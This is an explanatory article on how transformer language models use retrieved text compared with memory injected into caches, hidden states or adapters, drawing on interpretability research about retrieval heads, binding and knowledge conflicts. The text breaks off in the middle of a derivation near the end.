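# How language models use memory written into their internal states, compared with retrieved text

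## Retrieved text and the places where memory can be injected

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Training stores a great deal of knowledge in the network's weights, called parametric knowledge, but this knowledge is limited to what the training data covered. It does not include last week's report or the name of the user's husband. There are two broad ways to supply such information while the model is in use. Retrieval uses a search step to find passages and places them in the prompt as ordinary text. Memory injection changes numbers inside the model, either the vectors it computes as it runs or the weights themselves, without adding readable text to the prompt.

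A language model can answer a simple question correctly using either retrieved text or memory written into its internal states. It is harder to tell whether the model uses the two in different ways, and even asking that precisely requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### What a transformer computes

Most well-known models, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, are decoder-only transformers (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Such a model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Mark is a doctor" is about four tokens. The model then looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. Each row has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Wind (2026) added a memory to in *Prometheus Mind*.

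The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *The Life of a Token* (2026) says models usually have from a dozen to more than a hundred; Qwen3-4B has 36. Each layer computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the one already there. The sum is that position's hidden state after that layer, which the next layer takes as its input.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms each position by itself. For attention, the layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position up to *i*, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

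$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of a query or key. The weights sum to one, so adding an entry reduces the weight on the others. The causal mask restricts attention to positions up to *i*, in practice by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity (*DropKV*, 2026). A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

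Dot products alone carry no information about word order. Most current models therefore use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before the two are compared. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that older designs added position to the embeddings, whereas rotary encoding changes only the queries and keys. A key saved after the rotation and reused elsewhere still encodes its old position.

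After the last layer, the output matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and each token's score is the dot product of the hidden state with its row. "Doctor" becomes a likely next word when the hidden state points along the "doctor" row.

Because the causal mask prevents later tokens from altering earlier ones, the keys and values of earlier positions never change, and the model can keep them in a key-value cache. It fills the cache in one pass over the prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode), adding new keys and values as it goes. The cache grows in proportion to the text, a memory demand that *Cartridges* (2025) set out to reduce. For text that went through the model in the ordinary way, the cache holds no information beyond the hidden states, because each key and value is a fixed function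 of the hidden state at its layer. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives the formal argument. The argument does not cover caches trained or assembled by other means, because their keys and values need not come from any hidden states.

### Search, paste, generate

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and pastes the best matches into the prompt with the question. The model then generates an answer from the whole prompt. It processes the pasted tokens the same way as typed ones.

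In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) used a typical retrieval setup. They indexed their documents in chunks of 1,024 tokens, searched with each question as written, retrieved one to ten chunks, and joined the results in the order the search returned them.

In Wind's sample conversation, a user named Emma mentions that her husband Mark is a doctor and later asks, "What is Mark's profession?" A RAG system would save the sentence, retrieve it when the question arrived, and send the model a prompt containing both. Every layer would compute keys and values for "Mark", "is", "a" and "doctor". At the end of the question, where the answer begins, attention could then put weight on "doctor" and copy its information forward. This copying is done mostly by certain attention heads, known as retrieval heads.

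Injected memory often needs a search step too. Rakotonirina and colleagues retrieved stored caches for each question the same way they retrieved text, and Wind's system looks up facts in a structured store. Injected memory and retrieved text can share a search engine and differ only in the form the model receives.

### Five ways in for one fact

"Mark is a doctor" can enter the computation at five places.

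| Entry point | What the store holds | Where it enters | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The sentence | Before the first layer, as ordinary embeddings | Yes |
| Soft tokens | One or more vectors as long as an embedding | Before the first layer, beside the embeddings of the question | No |
| Key-value cache | Pairs of keys and values | In the attention step of one, several or all layers | No, unless somebody also keeps the text behind it |
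| Hidden state | A vector to add | At one or more chosen layers | No |
| Weights | Small matrices that alter the model's own | Wherever the altered weights sit, often in every layer | No |

A soft token is a continuous vector that takes the place of a word's embedding in the model's input. In *Memorilla* (2026), a trained memory module produces a few soft tokens and puts them before the question. The unchanged model attends to them with its existing layers. Training scores the module only on the answer tokens, so a soft token for Emma's husband could be any vector that leads the model to answer "doctor", even if it doesn't resemble the embeddings of the original sentence.

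Memory can also be injected later, through the key-value cache, and methods differ in how they produce the entries. The simplest is to run the model over "Mark is a doctor" once and keep the resulting keys and values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) does this, and the stored entries still correspond to real words. *SR-KI* (2025) instead uses a sentence encoder to turn "Mark, profession" into a key and "doctor" into a value, and small trained projections fit both to the dimensions of the model's cache. The Cartridges method adjusts the entries directly by gradient descent until the model answers well. The last two methods produce a trained cache, whose entries need not match any text. *Memory Inception* (2026) inserts entries only at selected layers, whereas a sentence in the prompt produces keys and values at every layer.

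To inject a fact as a vector, one runs the model with the fact in the prompt and again without it, then subtracts the second hidden state from the first at some layer. The difference, perhaps scaled up, is later added while the model processes the question alone. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that adding the vector at the final layer at normal strength reproduced the output of the full prompt to within half a percent on three models. This result mostly confirms that the method works as intended, because the output depends on the final hidden state and restoring that state should restore the output. It is harder to find a vector that helps at an earlier layer or with a question other than the one that produced it. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes a method closer to this, which stores each experience as a single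 pooled shift and adds it at every layer whenever a new situation matches a stored key closely enough.

Attention weights each cached entry by how well it matches the query, so a poor match gets little weight. A vector added to the hidden state doesn't go through this matching step. It is added at whatever strength the software sets, even if it is irrelevant, unless a separate gate reduces or blocks it.

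The weights are the least localised place to put a fact. The common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original matrix $W_0$ alone and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ gives

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

as *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) writes it. The store holds only *A* and *B*. For a square matrix of 2,560 by 2,560 numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 64 has about 5% as many numbers as the original. Rakotonirina and colleagues trained one adapter per document at that rank and applied it to the feed-forward block of every layer. Nobody could point to the numbers in such an adapter that stand for "doctor", and while it is switched on it acts on every token that passes through, including those in a question about the weather.

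The entry point also determines how many layers process the memory. In Qwen3-4B, a sentence or soft token added at the input goes through all 36 layers, while a vector added after layer 30 goes through only the last six.

### Latent memory and the reasons for wanting it

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory for AI systems that act over many steps, defines latent memory as memory "carried implicitly in the model's internal representations". Its examples are the key-value cache, activations, hidden states and latent embeddings. The survey distinguishes latent memory from "token-level" memory, which is stored as human-readable text, and parametric memory, which is stored in dedicated sets of parameters. Soft tokens, caches and added vectors are therefore latent memory, while adapters are parametric memory. Injected memory is a broader term that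 covers both latent memory and adapters.

The boundary is not entirely strict. Hu and colleagues classify two systems as latent memory because both ultimately give the model a latent representation, although one generates memory with LoRA modules and the other updates a small network's weights as it runs.

People want such memory mainly because processing text takes a lot of computation. In the tests by Rakotonirina and colleagues, the documents alone averaged about 1,000 tokens for one set of financial reports and over 11,000 for a set of patient records, and a plain RAG system processes them again for every question. Loading ten trained caches at twentyfold compression took 30 to 50 milliseconds on their hardware, compared with 400 to 800 milliseconds to prefill the equivalent 120,000 tokens of text. Some of that advantage disappears when the same documents come up repeatedly, because a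 server can also save the cache of ordinary text.

Another complaint is that retrieved text crowds the prompt, which has a maximum length, and shares the model's attention with everything else there. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *The Latent Space* that natural language is wasteful because many of its tokens serve grammar and continuity, and that vectors can hold the same content more compactly.

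Persistence seems a weaker argument for storing memory as vectors. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, starts from the fact that a model discards its hidden states after each answer and keeps nothing between sessions. A text file also survives between sessions, though, and a RAG system can search it later. According to Jeong, the advantage of vectors is that gradient descent can train both the writing and the reading of the memory. But an operator can open a text store and correct Mark's profession by hand, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues warn that knowledge in caches or weights is harder to inspect or update.

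### "Reads" and "thinks with"

Wind makes a stronger claim than any of these. He writes that with RAG, "The model does not think with the memory; it reads it." Retrieved text has to pass through attention, where it competes with the user's question. He argues that the memory in his own system directly modifies the model's internal representations, so the model "thinks with" it. If he is right, injection would change how the model uses information as well as deliver it more efficiently.

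Wind's comparison table gives the injection point of Prometheus Mind as "hidden states", but according to the method section, the system inserts a key and a value into the attention step at layer 35 of 36 while the model produces the first token of its answer. That is a key-value entry, which the model reaches through attention, as it does retrieved text. The entry takes attention weight away from the rest of the prompt at that layer, just as a pasted word would, although a single entry at a single layer competes with the prompt much less than a page of text does.

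Other papers use the same terms just as loosely. *ActiveMem* (2026) describes its injection as operating entirely in hidden space, yet it puts its memory vector at the front of the key-value cache, where the vector serves as both key and value. *TransMem* (2026) works with hidden states in the literal sense, but its early version placed the memory module after the last layer, just before the output matrix, while the later version spreads small modules over several layers. Jeong's "latent-space memory" covers extra cache entries, newly inserted attention layers and a gated vector added to the hidden state. *Deep Fusion Memory* (2026) separates storage from injection entirely. It stores knowledge in the parameters of a separate network, whose output joins the main model's hidden states partway up the stack.

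So the label is a poor guide, and we should judge each method by where its numbers enter the model. The entry point matters a lot for Wind's claim. If "thinking with" a memory means anything measurable, it presumably means that later layers use the memory, for instance by combining "Mark is a doctor" with another fact to reach a conclusion that neither contains, instead of just raising the score of the word "doctor". An entry at layer 35 leaves at most one layer for that, while a sentence pasted into the prompt passes through every layer.

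## How a model reads retrieved text

When a RAG system puts "Mark is a doctor" before a question about Mark's profession, the embedding of "doctor" contains no information about Mark. Attention has to connect the two words, and the causal mask only lets information move forward, from "Mark" to "doctor". After some layers, the hidden state at "doctor" holds both the word's meaning and something about whose profession it is. Attention from the last token of the prompt then has to pick out that position among what may be thousands of others.

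### Linking names to facts

If the prompt also says that Anna is a pilot, the model must keep the two pairs separate. Researchers call this binding. The weights cannot hold a pairing that first appears in the prompt, so the hidden states must hold it.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair matching tags, which they call binding IDs. They worked mainly with a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and with prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. In their account, the hidden states for entity *e* and attribute *a* of pair *k* are simple sums:

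$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The *f* terms hold the content, and the *b* terms hold the tag. When asked where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two pairs' tags by averaging over many prompts. They added that difference to one country's hidden state and subtracted it from the other's, which swapped the tags without changing the countries. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from at least 0.99 to 0.03 or less. When they also swapped the people's tags, so that each person's tag matched the original country's again, accuracy returned to at least 0.97. Random vectors had almost no effect. This is strong evidence because the theory predicted both the drop in accuracy and the recovery. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from two families,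 although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

Two pairs make an easy prompt, however. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty groups ("Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam") and nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. They copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt into a run on another, having built the prompts so that each possible lookup method would produce a different answer. They found the models mixing several methods:

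- The positional mechanism looks up a group by its place in the order, much like the pair number *k* above.
- The lexical mechanism looks up the group that contains the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads straight to the answer token.

In Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the intended one. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make up for this, and which of them can work depends on word order. The lexical mechanism works for "What is Mark's profession?" but not for "Who is the doctor?", because "Mark" comes before "doctor" in the text, so the hidden state at "doctor" can contain "Mark" but the hidden state at "Mark" cannot contain "doctor".

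Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the pointer was not just the answer itself. They transplanted a hidden state from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into a prompt that never mentioned cod. When they did this at the layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the state held a pointer, since the new prompt had no "cod" to point to. One layer later, the same transplant produced "cod". A simple formula that mixes all three mechanisms matched Gemma's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly.

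Even to answer a plain factual question, the model does some computation over the retrieved text before it copies anything. Reading therefore involves more than Wind's contrast between "reads" and "thinks with" suggests.

### The heads that fetch the answer

Once the model has located the right position, the retrieval heads bring the content forward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them with the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if it puts its largest attention weight on a needle token and the model outputs that same token at that step. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head *h* copies and *k* is the set of tokens in the needle, then

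$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

An attention head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and roughly half or more scored zero.

They then masked retrieval heads, removing their contribution to the model. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, pushed every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered it much less. With a few retrieval heads masked, a model might state that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich but omit that it should be in Dolores Park. With more masked, it gave a fluent but wrong answer. When this happened, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, where a head's attention tends to go when it finds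 nothing relevant to retrieve. Sometimes an unmasked model also failed because its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on tasks without planted sentences, cutting the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. It made the model worse at problems it solved step by step in writing, but hardly affected answers given directly from parametric knowledge. The model apparently needs these heads for written reasoning because it keeps going back to the question and to its own earlier steps.

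Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tried to strengthen retrieval heads by training models to prefer their normal responses over those from a copy with these heads masked. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.4 to 48.7 on HELMET, a suite of long-text tasks. Masking other heads in the copy instead gave 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not depend on retrieval heads. On Qwen3-8B, the gain at that length was under a point, and masking random heads worked slightly better.

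### Revisions to the copying picture

Copying is a narrow definition of retrieval, because a head that finds the relevant passage for the model to paraphrase would score zero. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead scores heads by how much attention flows from the question's tokens to the passage that answers it, whatever the model then writes. It uses 70 examples from a realistic test of long chat histories.

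In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads on this measure were also among the top 32 copying heads. Masking the 32 query-focused heads reduced performance on the needle test almost to zero. Masking the 32 copying heads reduced it much less, even though they were selected using that test, perhaps because finding the passage and copying its words are partly separate tasks and the model has more spare capacity for copying.

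The set of heads that copy text also changes from word to word. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads were copying at each step of an answer. Llama-3.1-8B used 13 heads per step on average, but 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at some point. Overlap between consecutive steps was low, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 means the same set. Masking the heads active at each step did far more damage than masking the same number from the fixed list.

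That last result follows partly from the method, which removes exactly the heads that are copying the next word, whereas a fixed list will include some that are idle at that step. But Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, when they scored heads by attention to the supporting facts instead of by copying. They also found that the final hidden state predicts which heads will be active one or two steps later, and they call this internal planning. That seems to me too strong a term for a correlation, since a model partway through copying a sentence is likely to keep copying it.

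Position encoding also affects retrieval. Rotary encoding rotates pairs of dimensions in each query and key at different speeds. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, while slow pairs barely rotate over thousands of tokens. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) set the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions to zero in 30 retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B. Needle-in-a-haystack accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.18, compared with 0.98 when he zeroed 32 random dimensions. Retrieval over a distance presumably depends on the slow dimensions because position changes them least, so a query can still match a distant key by content.

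A milder version of the intervention, with 16 dimensions, hardly affected OLMo-2's predictions of ordinary text. In Qwen2.5-7B it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 10%, so the slow dimensions in that model also help predict ordinary text. The direction of the effect was the same in all five models that Bayram tested. When he masked whole heads, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00 in OLMo-2 and to 0.58 in Qwen2.5. Masking random heads did not reduce accuracy in either model.

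### When the text and the training disagree

So far, the answer has appeared only in the prompt. If a retrieved passage says that Paris is the capital of Italy, the model has two candidate answers, Paris from the passage and Rome from its training. This is called a knowledge conflict. Passages can also contradict each other, as can parts of the training data. Context faithfulness is how closely the answer follows the supplied text, both in these conflicts and in easier cases where the model might overlook the text.

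To measure a conflict, researchers need to know what the model would have answered without the passage. *Task Matters* (2025) counts something as parametric knowledge only if the model gives the same answer under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. The experimenter then adds a contradictory statement and, as in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), sorts the answers into those that follow the text, those that follow the training, and those that do neither. Sorting answers this way misses cases where the passage shifts the probabilities without changing the answer, so *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses a persuasion score based on how much the passage moves the whole distribution of outputs. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also checks whether the model mentions the conflict in its answer or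 its reasoning, which would often matter more to a user than which source it followed.

The results depend heavily on the set-up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects several that look contradictory:

- In one experiment, models kept to their training 47% of the time when somebody had swapped a name in the passage.
- In another, they followed the text 96% of the time when the false passage was fluent and coherent.
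- With 50 to 100 passages instead of one, answers from training fell below 3.6%.
- GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, and 33.7% when the prompt also contained a plausible but conflicting passage.

The paper attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to the quality of the evidence. Models do not trust context at a single rate, and the GPT-5.2 result shows that following the text can be wrong.

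Benchmarks of context faithfulness usually alter facts in a passage and check whether the model's answers match the altered version. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested models on one such benchmark, ConFiQA. On single-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's exact answer 49% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 64%. On questions with several altered facts and several reasoning steps, the figures fell to 22.5% and 50%. Both models scored below 4% without the passage, so they did use it, but not reliably.

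Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, measure faithfulness partly through copying. Copy coverage is the fraction of an answer's words that lie in fragments taken from the passage, and copy density gives more weight to long fragments. Across six models answering 839 questions, those that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. Six models is a small sample, and an answer can score well on these measures by copying the wrong sentence. Still, Long and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 365 examples to prefer high-copying answers, and it scored 92.8% on FaithEval, a benchmark with counterfactual passages, against 80.2% for the best competing method. Their analysis suggests that the training changed the model's representation of the passage little and mainly reduced its confidence in its own knowledge.

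### Copying is easier to induce than recall

These experiments record which of the competing answers the model gave. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to change that answer by intervening inside the model.

They began with facts from 27 relations, such as which continent a place is on. For each fact they chose a false answer and had GPT-5-mini write two sentences containing it. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one sentence stated that it is in the Americas. The other mentioned the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds, which has nothing to do with the question. The dataset has 7,642 entries. At a given layer, they averaged the hidden states for the irrelevant sentences and subtracted the average for the relevant ones:

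$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

This is a steering vector, a direction added to hidden states to push the model towards some behaviour. A positive coefficient $\alpha$ should make the model treat the passage as irrelevant and recall the true answer. A negative $\alpha$ should make it copy from a passage it would otherwise ignore. The vector was added at the false answer in the passage, at the subject of the question or at the last token.

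The researchers tested Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2-1B and T5Gemma-2B, which reads the prompt with a separate encoder. They took questions from two public sets, PopQA and EntityQuestions, and kept only those where a model could produce both the true and the false answer depending on the context. They tested recall with an authoritative false statement and copying with a vague one, roughly that official logs include an entry for the false answer.

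Restoring recall required a strength of +30, applied in early layers. On PopQA, this raised the share of true answers from near zero to as much as 66% for Gemma, 74% for T5Gemma and 25% for OLMo. Inducing copying required a strength of only −3, applied in middle layers for the two larger models, and copying peaked at 34%, 46% and 15%, respectively. At a strength of +100 or −100, the output became nonsense.

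Copying therefore peaked lower than recall, which makes the paper's subtitle, "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall", a little misleading. Copying was easier to induce in the sense that it took a tenth of the intervention strength, reduced fluency only slightly and worked from any of the three positions. Restoring recall sharply raised perplexity and worked only at the false answer itself. At the last token, the intervention reduced copying but did not bring back the true answer. Farahani and colleagues conclude that by then the model has already accepted the passage.

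In Gemma, across 1,434 questions, adding the vector at the false answer reduced later attention to it and increased attention to the subject of the question. The probabilities then switched from the false answer to the true one. The feed-forward blocks changed only slightly, though one might expect recall to show up there.

This asymmetry may not be general. The prompt told the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it was there, and to use their own knowledge only otherwise. That instruction could itself make copying easy to trigger and hard to suppress, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have affected their measurements. The models are also very small by current standards, the passages come from templates, and the effects were much weaker in OLMo. It seems safer to conclude that the model's treatment of a passage depends on hidden states at the passage's own tokens,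 and that a vector added there can control how the model reads the text by redirecting its attention.

A conflict between a statement in the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge can also be detected in the hidden states. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, statements that agreed with that knowledge and statements that contradicted it produced two separate clusters of hidden states. The clusters tended to be further apart in later layers, though not steadily, and were less distinct when the prompt contained irrelevant text. A small classifier trained on hidden states could flag the conflicting statements. The researchers marked the flagged statements in the prompt and fine-tuned the model to attend to them more, and Qwen3-8B's score on ConFiQA's single-step questions rose from 64% to 94%. This doesn't show that the model was using the conflict signal before fine-tuning, because the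 researchers changed several things at once and a classifier can find information in a hidden state that later layers don't use.

### Position, distraction and length

The best-known failure of reading is "lost in the middle". Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models used information in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information at either end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that this dip in the middle follows from the transformer's structure. The dip exists before any training and deepens, relative to the end of the prompt, over the first 100 training steps. That is a tiny part of training, though, and the paper leaves open whether suitable training can remove the dip.

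Later findings are less uniform. According to the review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning of a prompt and others the end, and this preference changes with the prompt's length. In realistic retrieval, the effect of position can become marginal because the bias acts on distracting passages as well as useful ones.

Large position effects still occur in recent models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among other problems that were already solved, in prompts of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% of the problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Repeating the problem in the middle raised MiMo to 70% and Kimi to 92% but left Qwen at 4%. Adding a copy at the end brought all nine tested models within 4 percentage points of their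 accuracy with the problem at the end. At 64,000 tokens, adding this copy worked fully for only two of the four models compared. I would expect smaller effects in a RAG system, because it usually puts the question last and only the evidence moves, whereas this test moves the task itself.

Distraction is probably a more practical problem than contradiction. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when the researchers added passages that resembled the question but did not help answer it. That is nearly as low as the 56% it scored when the passage contradicted its training. A search engine that fails to find a useful passage is likely to return this kind instead.

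Longer prompts also lower scores. In Ma and Okazaki's baseline results on HELMET, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.0 at 8,000 tokens to 46.4 at 128,000, and Qwen3-8B from 53.2 to 44.7. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct dropped from 43.7 to 25.0 by 64,000. Longer prompts generally contain more distractors too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. Simply cutting out the middle of the prompt doesn't fix the problem. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a model can still be using text that is hard for it to use, and that cutting the middle removes the answer if the answer was there. Selecting by relevance works better. When Zhang and colleagues used their query-focused heads to pick out the most relevant parts of a long prompt and ran Llama-3.1-8B on those parts alone, its performance improved by over 10% over reading the whole prompt.

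### What attention weights show

Much of this evidence involves attention weights, but a large weight on "doctor" does not prove that the model used the word, for several reasons.

An attention weight applies to a position, and by the middle layers a position holds information about more than its own word. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token right after a name also carried the name's binding information, so a head attending to a comma may be retrieving a fact. A large weight also adds little to the head's output if the value vector it multiplies is small. Some positions, especially the first token, receive high attention whatever the question is, so Zhang and colleagues subtract the attention that a passage receives when the question is just "N/A".

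Attention can still help flag hallucinations, but not consistently. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the share of attention that goes to earlier text. This share was clearly higher for faithful outputs than for hallucinated ones on a set of news summaries, but the shares overlapped on a set of factual questions. The spread of attention was a more consistent sign. It was wider for hallucinated outputs on both sets, though only slightly on the summaries.

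Which heads count as retrieval heads depends on how they are detected. Bayram compared two reasonable detection methods in Qwen2.5 and found that the resulting sets of heads overlapped by only 22%, although his main conclusions held for both.

Interventions such as masking or swapping hidden states give better evidence, because they show whether changing the supposed cause changes the answer. But they can understate a cause's importance, since other heads may compensate for the disabled ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, disabling the slow rotary dimensions in 30% of the retrieval heads lowered needle accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, while disabling them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 98 points. Testing only 30% of the heads might therefore have suggested that those dimensions hardly mattered.

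## How attention combines memory with the prompt, and when a stored cache is the same as text

Retrieved text and any memory that software places in the key-value cache both reach an attention head as keys and values, so the same formula applies to them. Working through that formula for a single head is more informative than labels such as "reads" and "thinks with".

### How much attention the memory gets

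Take one head at the last token of a question. Its query $q$ meets two sets of entries, the memory entries $M$ and the ordinary prompt tokens $C$. Entry $j$ has the score $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, and the sums of the exponentiated scores are

$$Z_M = \sum_{j \in M} e^{s_j}, \qquad Z_C = \sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j}$$

The head averages all the values, weighting each by its exponentiated score:

$$o = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{j \in M} e^{s_j} v_j}{Z_C + Z_M}$$

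Without the memory, the output would be the prompt's sum divided by $Z_C$. Call that $\text{Attn}(C)$, and define $\text{Attn}(M)$ in the same way for the memory alone. The two sums in the numerator are then $Z_C\,\text{Attn}(C)$ and $Z_M\,\text{Attn}(M)$, which gives

$$o = (1-g)\,\text{Attn}(C) + g\,\text{Attn}(M), \qquad g = \frac{Z_M}{Z_M + Z_C}$$

The number $g$ is the attention share, the fraction of the head's weight that goes to the memory.

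Suppose the prompt has two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, so that $Z_C = e^2 + e^1 \approx 10.1$. A memory entry with a score of 3 has $Z_M = e^3 \approx 20.1$ and receives about two thirds of the attention. If its score is −2 instead, $Z_M = e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ and it receives about 1%.

| Memory score | Memory's share *g* | Weight on first prompt token | Weight on second prompt token | Ratio of the two |
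|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.72 |
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 2.72 |

The ratio between the prompt tokens stays the same because the memory changes only the denominator that they share.

The share $g$ therefore makes a cached memory's influence depend on its relevance to the query. A fixed vector is added to a hidden state at the same strength for every query, although later layers may process it differently.

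A memory with a low score still gets some attention, because exponentials are always positive and so $g$ never reaches zero. In this example, twenty irrelevant entries with scores of −2 would together take 21% of the attention. A new LoRA adapter, by contrast, usually starts with one of its two matrices at zero, which leaves the model unchanged. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference geometrically. The changes that LoRA can make start at the original model, while prefix tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the prompt, follows a curve that doesn't pass through it.

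A long prompt can dilute a memory in the cache just as it dilutes a retrieved sentence. In a made-up example, an entry with a score of 3 gets a 0.67 share of the attention. Adding a thousand prompt tokens with scores of 0 cuts that share to 0.02, and the entry's score would have to rise to about 7.6 to restore it.

### What a prefix cannot do within one layer

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived a general limit on prefix tuning from this formula. Prefix tuning puts trained vectors in front of the prompt at every layer and keeps the model's parameters frozen. The prefix changes a prompt token's attention weight from $A_{ij}$ to $(1-g)A_{ij}$. The factor $1-g$ is the same for all the prompt tokens, so the prefix cannot change which of them a head attends to most. In their example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can change that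 within the layer. They also checked this on the first layer of LLaMA.

A single prefix vector can add only one fixed direction to the head's output, with a strength that depends on the query. A longer prefix provides more directions to mix. However, the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined received nearly constant attention whatever the input. Such a prefix behaves much like a fixed vector, even though the model reaches it through attention. Training therefore may not produce keys that weight the prefix vectors by their relevance to the query.

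Text placed before a question is a special case of a prefix, so it has the same limit. Within one layer, neither a retrieved passage nor a cached memory can change how an attention head ranks the question's tokens. Adding a vector to those tokens' hidden states before the layer can change the ranking, because it changes their queries and keys.

Petrov and colleagues demonstrated this limit with a one-layer, one-head transformer trained to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix tuning scored 0% because the head still attended to the smallest digits first. When they instead pretrained a model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), a prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

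Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a 40-layer model that had learned to sort and to add as separate tasks reached 93% on sorting and then adding one, but only 1% on a new task, replacing each element with the number of times it occurs. A four-layer model reached 92% on this counting task with a LoRA adapter, but stayed at 0% with a prefix that had the same number of trainable parameters.

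This restriction matters much more for teaching skills than for supplying facts. A model that can already look up a person's profession in its prompt can look up Mark's without a new attention pattern.

### How deeper layers escape the limit

The argument covers a single layer because it assumes that the prompt's own hidden states haven't changed. After the first layer they have. Let $t_i$ be the attention output at position $i$ without the prefix, $\mu$ the prefix's value vector, and $\alpha_i$ the prefix's share at that position. The output with the prefix is

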